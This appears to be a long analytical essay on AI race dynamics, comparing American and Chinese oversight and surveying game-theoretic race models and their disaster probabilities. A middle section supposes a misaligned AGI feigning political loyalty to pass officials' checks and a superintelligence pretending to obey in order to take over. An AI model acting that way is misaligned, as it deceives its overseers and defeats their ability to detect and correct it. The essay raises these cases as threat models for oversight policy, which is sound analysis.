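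Someone who fears misalignment has some reason to prefer Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to DeepSeek or xAI, because the first three test for more dangers, disclose more, and employ more people who work on alignment. If alignment is difficult but solvable, that effort could be decisive. But so far it has produced a clear advantage only in resistance to misuse, and nobody has shown that it makes their AI less likely to turn against its builder.

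### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous AI sooner

A government could make up for careless companies by stopping them in time. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies China's elite, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Chinese Communist Party would do this out of self-interest, because its fear of losing control could lead it to watch advanced AI closely. Some listeners have gone further, arguing that if the Party cares most about staying in power, it should be especially alarmed by a machine that might take that power away. By this argument, the people who think worst of the Party's motives have the most reason to trust it on this one issue.

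China's government can shut down an industry. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in the main school subjects, and within months the ban had destroyed most of an industry worth around $100 billion. The companies couldn't sue, and no opposition party defended them. An American president who tried to close OpenAI would face lawsuits, lobbyists and worried investors.

But America can act quickly too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026. Suspending a product is easier than ending the research behind it, though, and it isn't clear that either government would end that research while the other continued. Party leaders who fear rebellious AI also fear American dominance, and they might accept the risk of rebellion to avoid being dominated,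 just as American politicians might.

The Party also can't stop a danger it doesn't know about, and Chinese officials have strong reasons to hide bad news. In the spring of 2003, the authorities in Beijing concealed most of the city's SARS cases until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. The leadership then dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and the outbreak was over within about two months. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. Four days later, the police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false rumours.

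In 2003 the leadership acted forcefully once the truth came out, much as Shih's argument would predict. But that depended on a man willing to break the rules, and what happened to Li in Wuhan gave others a reason not to do the same. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who saw a model deceiving its testers might be able to warn the Party privately, but the warning would have to get past managers whose careers depended on the model and an official who had already approved it. If they ignored the engineer, he couldn't safely go to a newspaper.

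None of the three Chinese companies in the index has a public whistleblowing policy. American companies aren't always better. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. But American engineers can speak to a reporter or a senator, and California law protects them if they report a serious danger.

Party officials might also check an AGI's political loyalty when they should be checking its aims. MEXC notes that China's checks for forbidden content assume a model will behave in use as it did in the test. A misaligned AGI that wanted to survive would tell officials whatever they hoped to hear about Taiwan and Xi Jinping. Its apparent loyalty might then make them worry less about its real aims.

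The Party's desire for power could even make it less careful. Obedient AI would end its leader's dependence on officials and soldiers, so he would have a strong motive to believe the AI was safe. He might put it in charge of the security services years before a ruler less concerned with power would need to.

The Chinese Communist Party would probably be quicker than Congress to stop an AI that was openly defying orders. It seems less likely to discover one that was only pretending to obey. A superintelligence that meant to take over would have a strong reason to pretend. To catch such deception, it is better to have many people who look for problems and can announce what they find. This gives America an advantage, but only if its government would act on their warnings.

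## How to calculate what the winner's identity is worth

The value of a better chance of catching a deceptive AI depends on how long the first builder's lead lasts and who controls the AI afterwards. People often argue about one of these questions as if answering it settled the others. Any formula that combines them relies on guesses about all of them.

Take two possible first builders, A and B. The expected difference between a future in which A comes first and one in which B does is

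D = L × (pA × vA − pB × vB)

L is the chance that the first builder's lead lasts long enough to shape the future. If it doesn't, the formula assumes that things turn out equally well whoever came first. The chance that a builder's AI stays under human control is p. The value of the future that the winner then brings about is v, on a scale where loss of control counts as 0 and a future in which many people share control counts as 1:

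v = (1 − c) × 1 + c × n

Here c is the chance that control ends up in a few hands, and n is the value of the future if it does.

People disagree about the value of each variable. L depends largely on whether rivals can speed up too, p on how hard alignment is and how careful each builder is, c on whether courts and legislatures could still restrain a ruler, and n on how that ruler would behave and how long the regime would last.

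### A worked example

Suppose A is an American builder. B is a Chinese builder in every row except the last. All the numbers are invented. L is 0.5 and n is 0.4 throughout.

| Case | pA | pB | cA | cB | vA | vB | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.144 |
| Control is unlikely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.036 |
| American checks mostly fail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.024 |
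| B is a less careful American company | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.082 |

A difference of 0.144 is worth as much as a 14.4 percentage point increase in the chance that people share control of the future rather than lose it, which would be an enormous benefit. In the last row, the two companies are under the same government and differ only in how careful they are, but the choice between them still matters more than half as much as the choice between countries in the first row.

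When both builders are equally likely to keep control, the formula reduces to

D = L × p × (cB − cA) × (1 − n)

Because the terms multiply, one very small term makes the winner's identity almost irrelevant, even if the others are large. Someone who accepts the first row but thinks the lead has only a one in twenty chance of lasting gets a difference of 0.0144.

### What coming first could cost

In the first row, A's advantage disappears if winning requires A to cut so many corners that pA falls from 0.8 to about 0.45, since 0.45 × 0.82 is about the same as 0.8 × 0.46. The margin is this wide only if cutting corners turns a certain defeat into a certain victory.

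Suppose instead that racing raises A's chance of coming first from 50 to 60 per cent, but the haste makes whoever wins less likely to keep control. Suppose also that if the lead doesn't last, a future under human control is worth 0.64, halfway between vA and vB. Without the race, the chance of keeping control is 80 per cent, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. With the race, the future is worth 0.658 times the new chance of control, so racing does harm if that chance falls below about 78 per cent. Such a small drop is enough because losing control would destroy what either winner might have achieved, while racing only moves ten points of probability from B to A.

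### What the formula leaves out

Some futures could be worse than losing control. If rule by a few people were as bad as shared control is good, n would be −1 and the difference in the first row would rise to 0.48. It would then be better if a Chinese builder lost control of its AI than kept it. Davidson tentatively thinks a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, which implies that n is below 0.

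With more than two builders, the value of helping A depends on whom A displaces. If an American company that finishes first because of the help displaces a similar American company three times out of four, and B only once, the help achieves a quarter of what the first row suggests.

The terms also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI progress is explosive. If it is, the lead certainly lasts, but people have only a 60 per cent chance of keeping control. If it isn't, the lead never lasts and people certainly keep control. On average L is still 0.5 and p is still 0.8, but the difference is 0.108 instead of 0.144, because the lead lasts only when control is less likely. Perfectly obedient AI would raise both p and c, because it would also obey someone who wanted to seize power.

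People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about v. A loyal member of the Chinese Communist Party, for example, might choose values that made D negative. The formula measures value for the whole world, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish from a country's own interest. A government that counted only its own citizens would put a much lower value on a rival's victory, and would find the race more attractive than the world should.

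### Racing to the Precipice

The formula also treats p as fixed, but builders choose how careful to be, and their choice depends partly on how much they think it matters who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes what happens when several teams make this choice at once.

Each of N teams has a random capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

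In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". At 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. They set aside enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer the disaster. If the lead always lasts, A's enmity towards B in the earlier formula is 1 − vB/vA. This is 0.44 in the first row and 0.12 when American checks mostly fail.

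The greater a team's enmity e, the more risk it will accept. A team that would otherwise certainly lose to a rival with safety level s should be willing to cut its own safety to (1 − e) × s to win. With e = 0.44 and s = 0.8, this gives the 0.45 calculated above. With e = 1, the team would accept almost any risk.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in N in which it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s × e/μ = 1/N, so s = μ/(eN), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know more. In the table, Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

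| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster for small μ | Chance of disaster for larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(eN) | 1 − μ/(eN), if μ < eN | 0 |
| Its own | x/(eN − e + 1) | 1 − μN/((N + 1)(eN − e + 1)), if μ < eN − e + 1 | (eN − e + 1)^N / ((N + 1)μ^N) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(N + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(N + 1)) + (μ − e)^(N + 1) / (e(N + 1)μ^N) |

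With μ = 1, these equations give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always increases risk. Adding teams usually does too, but it can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

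So convincing people that the winner matters makes disaster more likely, even if they are right to believe it. The teams also do worse by their own standards. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, each team's expected payoff simplifies to the average safety level times 1 − e(N − 1)/N. For two teams that know each other's capability, the payoff falls from 0.86 to 0.17 as enmity rises from 0.1 to 1.

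This very simple model assumes that the highest score always wins, every team has the same enmity, and no team can refuse to build AI. Its percentages aren't forecasts, and later models change some of its conclusions.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, country 1 beats country 2 with probability

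exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

When m is low, the weaker country often wins by chance. When m is very high, the stronger one almost always wins, as in the original model. If countries learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less because they are far apart, or cut safety drastically because they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than each country knowing only its own, unless m is high. They note that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

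A longer lead isn't always safer either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and co-authors found that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up. This complicates the argument that an American lead would leave time for safety, since Chinese leaders who dreaded an American victory might respond to a longer lead by taking more risks.

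*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop can expect the other to follow. If they find out slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other may be too irrational to stop. So inspections that reveal whether a rival has stopped could help even where comparing capabilities would make the race fiercer.

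### When pausing is an option

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two countries either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Country i therefore expects

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

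Roussel and colleagues stress that catastrophe can be much worse than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues already allowed for this, because a worse catastrophe means lower enmity on their scale, with e = W/(1 + C). Adding the option of a complete pause is a more important change. If the two countries are equally strong and the stronger side usually wins, the equations imply that a country with enmity above about 0.39 will race even if its rival pauses. Below about 0.10, it will pause even if its rival races. In between, it will do whatever it expects its rival to do.

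The invented enmity of 0.44 is just high enough to rule out a stable pause, while an enmity of 0.12 would allow one if each side trusted the other. These thresholds depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk, and each country chooses only once in the model. But the results suggest that a modest change in how much the winner seems to matter could decide whether an agreement is possible.

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the fear of losing can't by itself make a pause unstable. In its model, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, so a country deciding whether to break the agreement is choosing between a world without superintelligence and its own gamble on building it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make the gamble unattractive, however bad losing would be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues,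 somebody still wins after a pause, so it still matters who. The two models differ on whether a pause would end the race or only slow it down. Even if it ended the race, a country that dreaded losing would need more assurance that its rival wasn't cheating.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate risk, both can be equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is an equilibrium of the two. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models until release, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival responds.

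### Racing without enmity

Companies may race even if none of them thinks a rival's victory would be bad for the world. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that want a commercial prize. In its main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If all three followed a rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the example can't show how dangerous the real race is. It is more useful for separating the causes of racing.

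The risk would fall to 12 per cent if the prize no longer depended on speed, but only to 33 per cent if the labs still competed for the prize and each took into account all the danger its own research created. Persuading the labs that they share the same values would not change the risk in this model, because they are competing for money.

Better safety research makes speed less dangerous, so labs speed up and lose part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than if the rule bound everyone.

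*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

All these models assume that the competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in a simplified race and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices reflected their attitudes to risk, but also their early habits, what their opponent did, and the fear of falling behind. Presidents and chief executives are very different from volunteers in an experiment, but they have much more to lose by falling behind.
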